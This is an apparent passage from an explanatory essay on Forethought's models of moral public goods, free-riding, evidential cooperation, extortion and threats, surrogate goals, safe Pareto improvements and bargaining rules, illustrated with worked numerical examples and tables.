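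If people divide the wealth equally, each has $10,000. Without coordination, each makes the same calculation as the ruler and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. In total, they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private projects.

Now suppose they can make a binding agreement that everyone will contribute the same amount to the shared good. For each dollar a person gives, the shared good gets ten billion dollars, which are worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects and, once x reaches 100, more than the value of another dollar spent on basics. Each person therefore spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

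| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Utility of each person who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| Ten billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination moves almost all the money to the shared good but only about doubles each person's utility, from about one ten-billionth of what they would have had as sole ruler to about two ten-billionths. On a moral view that values only the shared good, the fraction retained rises from 0 to 0.99.

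The model also has a sharp threshold: the shared good gets money only if more than five billion people join the agreement. If only four billion joined, a dollar spent on the shared good would be worth 0.02 to each of them, less than a dollar spent on private projects, and the shared good would again get nothing. Forethought chose these numbers as an illustration and is very unsure of the real ones. It considers it quite plausible that people will value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be a few billion.

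Forethought concludes from the model that power should be widely distributed, since having more contributors makes the shared good cheaper for each of them. It also concludes that how selfish people are may matter less than what their shared goals turn out to be. Above the threshold, someone who cares very little about the shared good puts all her money beyond basics into it, just as a much more altruistic person would.

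### Free-riding and the attempts to prevent it

Each person in the model would do even better by breaking the agreement while everyone else kept it. She would get 260 from her own basics and private projects and about 495 from the shared good, or about 755 in total, compared with 505 if she contributed. Everyone has the same incentive, and if everyone breaks the agreement, each gets 260.

Governments deal with this today by taxing people, but people have to pay whether or not they value what the taxes fund. Suppose 100,000 of the million galaxy owners see no value in the shared good. If a government takes everyone's whole galaxy in taxes, those owners lose everything they care about. Exempting them would reduce the gain for the others only from a thousandfold to 900-fold, but then any owner could profit by pretending to be one of them. Friedman worried about a related danger, that a majority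 would use such taxes to benefit itself at the expense of an unwilling minority. He saw no solution except voters' self-restraint and goodwill.

Social norms are less coercive, since people contribute to win praise or avoid disapproval. Forethought doubts that they would work on a large enough scale, since social pressure is probably most effective in communities of at most a few thousand people. Norms may also promote arbitrary goals, and overly demanding norms are hard to renegotiate.

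Voluntary contracts seem more promising, because everyone gains if the shared good gets funded. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. If the contract needs everyone's signature, each person has a good reason to sign, but a single refusal makes it fail. If it needs only 90 per cent, it can survive a few refusals, but people can then refuse to sign and hope that enough others will.

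Forethought models this with N people who each decide, without knowing what the others do, whether to sign a contract to pay $1. The contract takes effect if at least a fraction q of them sign. A dollar for the shared good is worth m times as much to each person as a dollar for private projects. If the contract takes effect, someone who signed gains mqN − 1 and someone who did not gains mqN. When everyone signs with the same probability, people are willing to leave the decision to chance only if

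Pr(exactly qN − 1 others sign) × (mqN − 1) = Pr(at least qN others sign)

The left side is a person's expected gain from the chance that her signature is decisive. The right side is the $1 she wastes if the contract would have taken effect without her, multiplied by the probability that it would have. With 1,000 people, an m of 1 per cent and a q of 90 per cent, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. It can also fail completely, because nobody gains from signing if nobody else does.

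A larger population makes the gains larger but also makes it less likely that any one signature is decisive. The same equation gives these results when q is 90 per cent:

| People | m | Benefit for each $1 paid | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | $9 | 33 per cent |
| 1 million | 0.1 per cent | $900 | about 81 per cent |
| 100 million | 0.001 per cent | $900 | about 0.1 per cent |
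| 100 million | 0.1 per cent | $90,000 | 99 per cent |

Forethought puts the chance of success in the third row at 0.001 per cent, but its equation gives about 0.1 per cent. Either way, a deal that returns $900 for every dollar almost always fails among 100 million people, though a deal with the same return would usually succeed among a million.

These figures assume that everyone follows the same strategy. If the 1,000 people could settle in advance which 900 had to sign, each of the 900 would have a reason to sign, because the contract would fail without her. But everyone would prefer to be among the other 100, and a mistake by any one of the 900 would make the contract fail.

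Forethought finds similar problems with other voluntary schemes. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small reward if the contract fails, but people may still hold out in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato that certain voluntary schemes with a single round of decisions cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might do better, but Forethought has studied them less.

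Advanced technology could also make free-riding easier. If people expect someone to organise a contract, they could alter their minds so that they no longer care about the shared good. They would then refuse any deal to pay for it, the organiser would leave them out, and others would fund what they had originally wanted. The organiser could respond by committing in advance to a contract that requires a signature from everyone who has ever cared about the good. But people could try to alter their minds before the organiser made that commitment, so both sides would race to act first. Forethought therefore thinks that a government with the power to tax is currently the best way to fund moral public goods, despite its drawbacks.

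### Cooperation with distant agents

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) proposes a more speculative remedy that requires neither taxes nor contracts. It starts from the idea that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do. We can't contact or influence them, but our choices are evidence about theirs. If we take their values into account, they are more likely to take ours into account too. People now call this *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It appeals only to those who accept evidential decision theory (which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world) or a theory with similar implications.

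Forethought thinks that evidential cooperation suits moral public goods especially well. Someone who spends a dollar on simulations of herself learns that similar agents elsewhere probably spend theirs on simulations of themselves, which are worthless to her unless those agents are exact copies of her. If she spends it on a shared good, she learns that they probably do the same, and she values the result wherever it is. Her dollar therefore has a multiplier of roughly

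(correlated agents who share her shared goals) ÷ (correlated agents who share her private goals)

Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. Free-riding would no longer be worthwhile, because anyone who chose to free-ride would have to expect similar agents to do the same. Even a single ruler of the world would have a reason to fund the shared good, so the distribution of power on Earth would matter much less.

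The multiplier depends on how closely an agent's values are tied to the way she makes decisions. If a shared good is worth a thousandth as much to her as a private project, she should choose the shared good only if correlated agents who value it but not her private project outnumber those who value her private project by about a thousand to one, weighted by the strength of each correlation. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. The three writers of Forethought's article disagree about this, and therefore about the size of the multiplier.

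*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that the gains from trade can shrink quickly as agents become less confident that others have different values. An agent who is certain that all the relevant agents share her values has nothing to gain from trade. In one example with two kinds of agent and square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each kind assigns to the other, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

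Even if many correlated agents have other values, helping them requires working out what those values are. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim argues that small differences in mood or circumstances can break the link between two agents' decisions. The agents that remain correlated would either share one's own values or have values that are too hard to predict, and trying to help them would probably waste resources. He adds that the piece may not reflect his current views. A shared good makes prediction somewhat easier, since one only has to guess that distant agents value that good. It does not answer the objection that most correlated agents may already share one's private goals as well.

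### When people's wants are not linear

The models so far assume that people have linear wants. Forethought gives two reasons to expect this in a very rich society. People would soon satisfy their other wants and then spend mostly on their linear ones. People with diminishing returns might also end up with few resources, because they would be less willing to trade a secure holding near Earth for a larger but riskier one far away. But Forethought is very unsure what people will want, and it also works out what happens under several other assumptions.

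Suppose that N people have diminishing returns from both private projects and the shared good, with U = √x + k√g, where x now covers all private spending. The ratio of shared to private spending is then k² for a single ruler, k²/N for people who don't coordinate, and k²N for people who do. Coordination raises the ratio a great deal, but spreading wealth without coordination lowers it, because a ruler soon runs out of private projects that are worth much to her, while each of N poorer people still has plenty.

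The next table shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good under several kinds of preferences in a society of 1,000 people. The numbers are chosen to make the differences clear.

| Preferences | Single ruler | No coordination | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: U = x + 0.01g | 0 | 0 | 100 per cent |
| Square roots: U = √x + 0.1√g | 1 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 91 per cent |
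| Logarithm: U = ln(x + 1) + 0.000001g, with 2 billion units of resources | 99.95 per cent | 50 per cent | 99.95 per cent |
| Satiation: U = min(x, 1) + 0.0005g, with 2,000 units of resources | 99.95 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Fixed budget share of 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the logarithmic case, coordination does slightly better than a single ruler, but the difference is too small to show in the table. With a satiation threshold, private spending brings no further benefit after the first unit. A ruler needs one unit for herself, but 1,000 people need 1,000 units between them. Coordination makes no difference here. Even if everyone gave a unit to the shared good, each person would gain only 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, so they all satisfy their private wants first. If the shared good were worth more than twice as much to them, they would coordinate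 to spend everything on it.

The last row may be closest to how people behave now. Someone who learns that a charity does far more good per dollar than she thought rarely gives much more of her income. Forethought compares this to a bargain between a selfish and an altruistic part of the same person, each of which controls a fixed share of the budget. People then spend the same amount on the shared good even if it becomes cheaper. If they spend a tenth of their resources on it and its value is proportional to what they spend, a view that values only the shared good loses 90 per cent of the possible value, however well people coordinate.

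Coordination did not reduce spending on shared goods in any of the cases that Forethought checked. The case for spreading power widely is weaker, because it depends on both people's preferences and their ability to coordinate.

### Which goods people would choose to share

People's wants range from the purely private, such as copies of themselves, through goods shared with their nation, religion or species, to the good of all conscious beings. A person doesn't always gain most by pooling resources with the largest group. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to her private projects, 0.01 if it benefits her nation and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that everyone values. She has a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion people. If each person contributes one unit, pooling with the nationalists is worth ten million to her (a billion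 × 0.01), while pooling with everyone is worth only one million (ten billion × 0.0001).

If the world consisted of ten such nations of equal size, each would put its resources into its own national good, and the universal good would get nothing. People would prefer the universal good only if they valued it more than a tenth as much as their national good. Pooling within nations thus turns a conflict between ten billion people into one between ten groups, which still need something like a hybrid good to do better than a tenth each.

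A universal agreement might also break up later. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no subgroup can make all its members better off by leaving. He proves that a stable compromise always exists if each person's utility is a sum of what the participants contribute, and if those who leave expect the worst response the others could efficiently make. If they instead expect the others to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. One reason is that an agreement between two parties can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, two religious groups might pool their galaxies for a form of worship that a third considers blasphemous.

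People who share no goals have no reason to pool their resources, but any group that does share a goal can gain by pooling without the rest. Suppose the million galaxy owners belong to ten equal groups, each with a different idea of the shared good. Everyone would still be 100 times better off than without pooling. But each idea would get only a tenth of the galaxies, so a linear moral view that valued only one idea would lose 90 per cent of the possible value. The loss would be larger if ideas of wellbeing diverged as technology advanced, as Forethought expects, and split people into more than ten groups.

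Finally, even a good that everyone values may have little value on the correct moral view, if there is one. People might coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which Forethought considers bad, or to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves, which it considers worthless. It would prefer that people spend the resources on themselves, which it thinks would do at least a little good. Someone who wants to leave the cosmos to its natural processes would welcome the preserves. Forethought expects such cases to be exceptions because few people's values are directly opposed. It also notes that a group with a shared goal may be easier to threaten.

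If there are objective moral facts, many people may give at least some weight to the best use of resources, so it would be a natural choice for a shared good. However, humans may care most about minds like their own, and fund societies of happy humans even when other minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Evidential cooperation might correct this bias by including aliens with very different histories. But the civilisations capable of such cooperation may all care about survival, growth and knowledge, because these are useful for almost any purpose. If the best use of resources is far better than most others, as the argument from fat tails suggests, a shared good that is only roughly right could still lose nearly all the achievable value.

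## How threats could cost more than compromise saves

Trade works because people can find out what others value and offer it, but they can also find out what others consider terrible and threaten to create it. Forethought warns that such threats could destroy most of the value that compromise offers, or even make the future worse than extinction.

### How a threat differs from a trade

In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice commits herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he gives in, he loses the resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If she had offered him a trade instead, he could have refused it and been no worse off.

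*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it.

| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

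Unlike a trade, Alice's threat leaves Bob worse off than the default whether or not he pays. The default is roughly what Alice would have done if she had simply pursued her own interests, which is to leave the button alone. The last two rows resemble gains from trade because both people are better off if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button.

The default is not always clear. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically extorts help from an egoist who would otherwise have walked past, yet most people benefit from such laws and consider them legitimate. Alice might also threaten to withhold something good that she could easily produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about this, because a threat of harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

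### Surrendered resources and executed threats

When a threat succeeds, its target gives up resources. On a linear view, a group that surrenders half of its galaxies loses half of the value it would have kept, but on a bounded view with a low limit, it may lose almost no value even if it surrenders a large share. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

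A threat that fails can do a different kind of damage, because the threatener may carry it out. Suppose that people spend a fraction t of all resources on the worst things they can do by the lights of some linear view, and that everything else goes to the best use on that view. If a unit of resources spent on harm does w times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the retained fraction is

V = (1 − t) − wt

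MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where t is 1 per cent. If goods and bads weigh equally, w is 1 and V is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. This is a loss of two percentage points, one because the resources produce nothing good and one because of the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, w is 100 and V is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future is worse than extinction.

A high w can reflect a moral judgement that suffering matters more than happiness. It can also reflect a physical fact, if creating some bads takes far fewer resources than creating any good that would make up for them. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods.

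The calculation is generous in one respect, since it gives the view all the resources that don't go to threats. In a compromise, a group has only a share r. If the threats use other people's resources and everything else those people do is neutral on the group's view, it retains

V = r − wt

With t still at 1 per cent, the results are as follows:

| w | All other resources serve the view | The group has a 10 per cent share | The group has a 1 per cent share |
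|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

A small group can therefore end up with nothing even if it weighs goods and bads equally. These figures assume that every executed threat is bad on the group's own view. If a hundred groups each faced threats against something different, each would suffer only a fraction of the harm. But many views count suffering as bad, so one executed threat that causes suffering could make the future worse on all of them.

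Even a small amount of harm can cancel the benefit of a compromise. In Tomasik's example about wild animals, compromise guaranteed each side 0.60 of the value of victory, while fighting gave each an average of 0.50. If 1 per cent of resources went to carrying out threats, a side for which w is 10 would lose about 0.10. It would then be no better off than if it had fought, provided the fight would not have caused similar harm.

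The size of t is hard to estimate because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. *Research priorities for preventing threats* raises the possibility that agents who could predict each other perfectly would never carry out threats. A threatener who foresaw that the other side would give in would not need to carry out the threat, and one who foresaw a refusal would not make it. A reader replied that a threatener could deliberately avoid finding out whether the other side would refuse.

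Mistimed commitments could also lead to disaster. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, neither successor can back down. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and that little public writing on threats exists, partly because people fear that spreading knowledge of them could make them more common.

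### Results for different moral views

Forethought works out what threats would mean for several types of view, assuming people spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats. The table gives its judgement of how likely a mostly-great future is on each view. As before, joint aggregation subtracts bads from goods before applying a limit, and separate aggregation subtracts them after applying it.

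| Type of view | If people carry out some threats | If people prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, separate aggregation, lower limit at least as far from zero as the upper one | Unlikely; at best as good as extinction | Likely |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, no lower limit or a very distant one | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Likely |
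| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain; unlikely without a good hybrid good | Unlikely without a good hybrid good |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely without a good hybrid good |

Separate aggregation does so badly because even a millionth of all the stars is far more than it takes to approach a low limit on either good or bad. The future's total good and total bad then both end up close to their limits, and they cancel out.

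Under joint aggregation, the tipping point described earlier comes at w = 10 for a group with a tenth of the stars, if 1 per cent of resources goes to executed threats.

The results in the middle column depend on the assumption about t, for which Forethought offers no evidence. It is also doubtful that preventing threats would be enough under separate aggregation. On some of these views, a single star system of suffering can rule out a mostly-great future (see the section on diminishing returns), and cruelty or neglect could produce one without any threat. The results in the bottom two rows are more reliable, because linear views already lose most of their value when several of them share resources, and threats only add to that loss.

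### The case from suffering-focused ethics

Some writers consider it a leading moral priority to reduce *s-risks*, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several moral views that support this priority. Some hold that an increase in suffering is acceptable only if it brings a much greater amount of good, and others that no amount of good can make up for the most intense suffering. Another view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

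According to the Asymmetry, filling a galaxy with happy people adds no value, so a group that accepts this view gains little from its share of a compromise, however large. Its potential losses depend almost entirely on what happens outside that share. People with such views would gladly give up galaxies in return for reliable limits on suffering, which also makes them an obvious target for threats.

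DiGiovanni argues that even people who reject these views should give considerable weight to preventing suffering. Nearly all moral theories agree that severe suffering is bad, even though they disagree about what is good, so preventing it is a robust choice for someone unsure which theory is right. Another, more practical reason is that a single failure may be enough to cause a huge increase in suffering, while an excellent future requires many things to go right at once.

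People who agree that something is bad can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so they matter less to anyone who expects the future to be very good. Others argue that moral uncertainty favours keeping humanity alive, so that people have time to reflect and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that human values have usually lost control in futures with s-risks too, so the argument supports preventing s-risks as well as extinction. *Research priorities for preventing threats* calls threats one of the most plausible causes of an s-risk, but leaves open whether they are the most likely.

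### Bans and refusals

The obvious remedy is to outlaw threats, and *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that their illegality may be the main reason extortion isn't more common today. But existing laws do not cover everything that could destroy value. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. They suspect that it would be very difficult to define objectively which threats matter.

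Technology could make threats even harder to tell from genuine offers. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, groups might alter themselves so that they produce things others consider bad unless paid not to. A group that had altered itself to enjoy mistreating animals could truthfully say that it would mistreat them anyway and was only offering to stop for a price. This is an extreme form of Ord's worry that people might start eating meat to be paid to give it up.

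A ban also needs someone to enforce it everywhere. Most groups have an interest in a ban while they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them. Support may fade among groups that become confident they will only make threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, so groups will also be tempted to leave the work to others.

A group can instead commit itself never to give in. If others believe this, they have nothing to gain by threatening the group. But the threatener can make a commitment too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly, since it is just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the target then gives in. A commitment to refuse protects a group's resources, but if someone threatens the group anyway, the threat is carried out. Groups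 with a high w have the most to fear from this.

Retaliation has a similar drawback. If Bob had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he were certain to use it if she attacked, her attack would cost her $2,500 instead of $500. She would be risking more than the $1,000 she hoped to gain. But if she attacked anyway, both would be worse off than if he had no button.

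### Surrogate goals

Another approach accepts that people may make threats and tries to make them harmless. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt an extra goal it doesn't currently care about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the agent comes to care enough about this *surrogate goal*, others will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill, so no one dies if they carry out the threat.

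In the earlier calculation, a view with w at 100 fell to −0.01 when 1 per cent of resources went to executed threats. If that 1 per cent went to platinum spheres instead, the view would retain 0.99. The agent has to respond to threats against the surrogate goal just as it would have responded to the original ones, so it can still lose resources by giving in. Baumann thinks this also makes the approach safer than refusing to give in, because threateners do as well as before and so have no reason to punish anyone for adopting it.

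A surrogate goal is difficult to get right, however. A threatener may know something about its own costs that makes the original threat more attractive. The threatened agent could compensate by making the surrogate goal an easier target, but this would weaken its bargaining position. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes another problem. Observers judge what agents care about partly by what they do, so an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres will not seem to care about them if it never uses resources to prevent them, and any resources it does use this way are wasted.

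Surrogate goals may also fail to deflect threats against things that several groups care about. A threat to kill someone puts pressure on her relatives too, but a threat to make a sphere that only she dislikes does not. Similarly, a threat to create suffering puts pressure on everyone who objects to suffering, so threateners may prefer to make that threat unless all those groups adopt matching surrogate goals. Baumann sees no clear way to bring that about.

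The first experiments tested whether language models can follow such a policy. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens to harm the model's user, and paired each threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both. Instructing it to do so worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best, and a three-step procedure came close. In that procedure, the model first decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

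The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. The study used models that were several generations old by 2026, such as GPT-4, and its scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. It also tested only the target's side. The value of the idea depends on whether threateners would choose to burn money, which the study did not test.

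Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of agreements called *safe Pareto improvements*, which change how parties bargain so that all of them do better whatever their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates them with a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Through binding commitments and payments to each other, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Each then gets −2 when both dare, because this leads to a real clash only five times in twelve, while a lone darer still gets 5. Since the change only rescales the payoffs, both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and they need not agree about who would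 have won.

Such agreements exist in almost every game if the players can also make contracts with outsiders that depend on the result. The main exceptions are games in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Peacefully dividing galaxies between two linear views is such a game. If either side can destroy value, it no longer is, and an agreement could prevent that destruction. But a bargain that includes everyone may leave no outsiders to contract with, and payments work only if both sides value the same currency.

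Parties may also refuse to take part, because the other side may demand more if conflict becomes less harmful, much as an insured driver may take more risks. DiGiovanni suggests taking part only if the other side would make the same demands either way, which requires a means of checking what it would otherwise have done. DiGiovanni thinks powerful AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but hasty commitments by earlier systems or their developers could rule them out.

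DiGiovanni sees an advantage in the fact that these agreements can leave bargaining power unchanged, because the parties then don't have to agree on a fair division. Such an agreement protects a weak group from the worst outcomes but doesn't increase its share. If the group would have given up half of its galaxies to prevent suffering, it will still give up that half to prevent the creation of platinum spheres.

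## How the bargaining rule changes the loss

Even when nobody makes threats, two groups can usually find many agreements that both prefer to no agreement. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among these agreements, and a group's loss depends on which rule it accepts.

A small example helps compare the rules. Two equally large groups divide one unit of a resource, such as a block of galaxies. One group has a linear view, and with a share x it retains a fraction x of the value it would get from the whole unit. The other has diminishing returns and retains a fraction √(1 − x) from the rest. Neither group values what the other does with its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

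### Six rules for one dispute

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the groups' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x is 2/3. The linear group retains 0.67 and the square-root group retains √(1/3), or 0.58.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. Changing the unit or the zero of a group's value scale must not affect the outcome. No other possible outcome may be better for one group without being worse for another. Groups in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option the groups would not have chosen must not change their choice.

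The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, from 1975, replaces the last condition with, roughly, the requirement that a group must not lose out when the options expand in its favour. Each group then gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the example, x must equal √(1 − x), so both groups retain 0.62.

The two solutions respond differently to limits. Suppose an old treaty bars the linear group from holding more than 70 per cent of the resource. The Nash solution stays where it was, because 67 per cent is within the limit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes because the most that the linear group could gain falls to 0.7, and the outcome moves to 0.50 for the linear group and 0.71 for the other. A defender of Nash will say that a limit nobody would have reached should make no difference, but a defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can reply that a group that could gain less has a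 weaker claim.

A third rule maximises the sum of the groups' values. The sum x + √(1 − x) is largest when x is 0.75, which gives the linear group a value of 0.75 and the square-root group a value of 0.50. This rule requires a common unit of value, and the choice of unit can change the result. If each unit of the square-root group's value counted double, the sum would be largest when that group received the whole resource. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would not change.

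The remaining rules are simpler. *Proportional division* gives each group resources in proportion to its size. A *lottery* gives each group a chance proportional to its size of controlling everything. *Majority rule* lets the larger group decide.

| Rule | Linear view retains | Square-root view retains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
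| Largest sum | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Proportional division | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Majority rule, if slightly more people hold the linear view | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under every rule except majority rule, the linear group's loss ranges from 0.25 to 0.50 and the square-root group's from 0.29 to 0.50. The first three rules give the linear group more than half of the resource, because the square-root group gets most of its value from the first part of its share and loses relatively little by conceding the rest. Under these rules, diminishing returns reduce a group's share even though they make the group easier to satisfy.

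### What each group can fall back on

These results apply when both groups get nothing without an agreement. If each would instead keep half of the resource, no bargain is possible, since any change would take away something that one group values. The linear group then retains 0.50 and the square-root group 0.71 under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

The result also depends on what each group would get without an agreement. If they would fight for everything with even odds, and the fight would destroy nothing, each group can expect 0.50, and the Nash solution gives the linear group 0.63 and the square-root group 0.61. If instead the square-root group already holds a quarter of the resource and would keep it, while the linear group would get nothing, the Nash solution gives the linear group only 0.41 and the square-root group 0.77. Securing that quarter raises the square-root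 group's final share of the resource from 33 to 59 per cent.

So for the linear group, changing the fallback can affect the loss as much as changing the rule. The fallback's influence also gives each side an incentive to make the other's fallback worse, which is one reason to make threats.

### When the rule hardly matters

The square-root view can be replaced with one that 1 per cent of the resource satisfies completely. Its value rises in a straight line to 1 at that point and then stays there. If the groups get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution and the largest sum both give the linear group 0.99 and the other group 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each group slightly more than 0.99. People who expect most views to be this easy to satisfy don't need to settle which of the three rules is best.

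The two groups still have to avoid the cruder rules. A lottery would give the easily satisfied group only an even chance of getting the 1 per cent of the resource it needs. Proportional division would give it another 49 per cent that it has no use for. It could hand this over without losing anything, but it would have no reason to unless it cared a little about the other group or got something in return.

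At the other extreme, when every view is linear, the rule matters little because no rule can do much. Groups often differ in size or power, and the *weighted* Nash solution allows for this by raising each group's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. Suppose that the weights w add up to 1, that groups with linear views divide all resources into shares r, and that they get nothing without an agreement. At the best division, moving a little from one group to another must leave the product unchanged, which requires w/r to be the same for every group. Since the shares also add up to 1, each group's share equals its weight:

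r = w

A group with a tenth of the bargaining power therefore keeps 0.10 and loses 0.90. Maximising the sum doesn't favour any division, since every division has the same total.

When a group values a share r of the resources at rᵃ, the weighted Nash solution gives it a share proportional to w × a, where w is its bargaining power. A group with a = 0.1 gets one eleventh of the resources when it bargains with an equally powerful linear group (a = 1). It keeps 0.79 of the value it would get from all the resources, and the linear group keeps 0.91.

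### The price of fairness

Economists and operations researchers have worked out how much a fair division can reduce the total. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis define this price as

(largest possible sum − sum under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible sum

They assume that every party would get the same value from having its way completely, and that the parties can also mix any two outcomes. With n parties who get nothing without an agreement, the price of the Nash solution is then at most

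1 − (2√n − 1)/n

They also consider *max-min fairness*, which first makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. With two parties whose best outcomes are worth the same, it usually coincides with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Its price is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Number of parties | Limit for Nash | Limit for max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 per cent | 11 per cent |
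| 4 | 25 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 9 | 44 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 81 per cent | 96 per cent |

In the example with the linear and square-root views, the loss is far below these limits, at about 0.5 per cent under the Nash rule and 1.1 per cent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The Nash solution does worst when a few groups can share a project and the others can't. Suppose there are 100 groups with linear views. Ten of them are fully satisfied by the same hybrid good, and each of the other 90 wants something that nobody else values. Spending everything on the hybrid good gives the largest sum, with 1 for each of the ten groups and nothing for the rest, for a total of 10. Under the Nash solution, only a tenth of the resources go to the hybrid good. The ten groups get 0.10 each and the other 90 get 0.01 each, for a total of 1.9, which is 81 per cent less.

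This worst case requires exactly √n groups to share a project, so the limit for Nash is exact only when n is a square number. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) reduces the limit for other values of n, and the reduction peaks when n is the product of two consecutive integers, such as 2, 6 or 12. With two parties, the largest possible loss works out at about 7 per cent instead of 9.

The price of fairness differs from the loss on a particular view. It compares the total value under the fair division with the largest possible total, so it needs a common unit, and it is zero whenever the two totals are equal. If 100 groups have linear views and there are no hybrid goods, the Nash solution's price of fairness is zero, yet each group loses 99 per cent of what it could have had.

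### One person's doubts as a bargain

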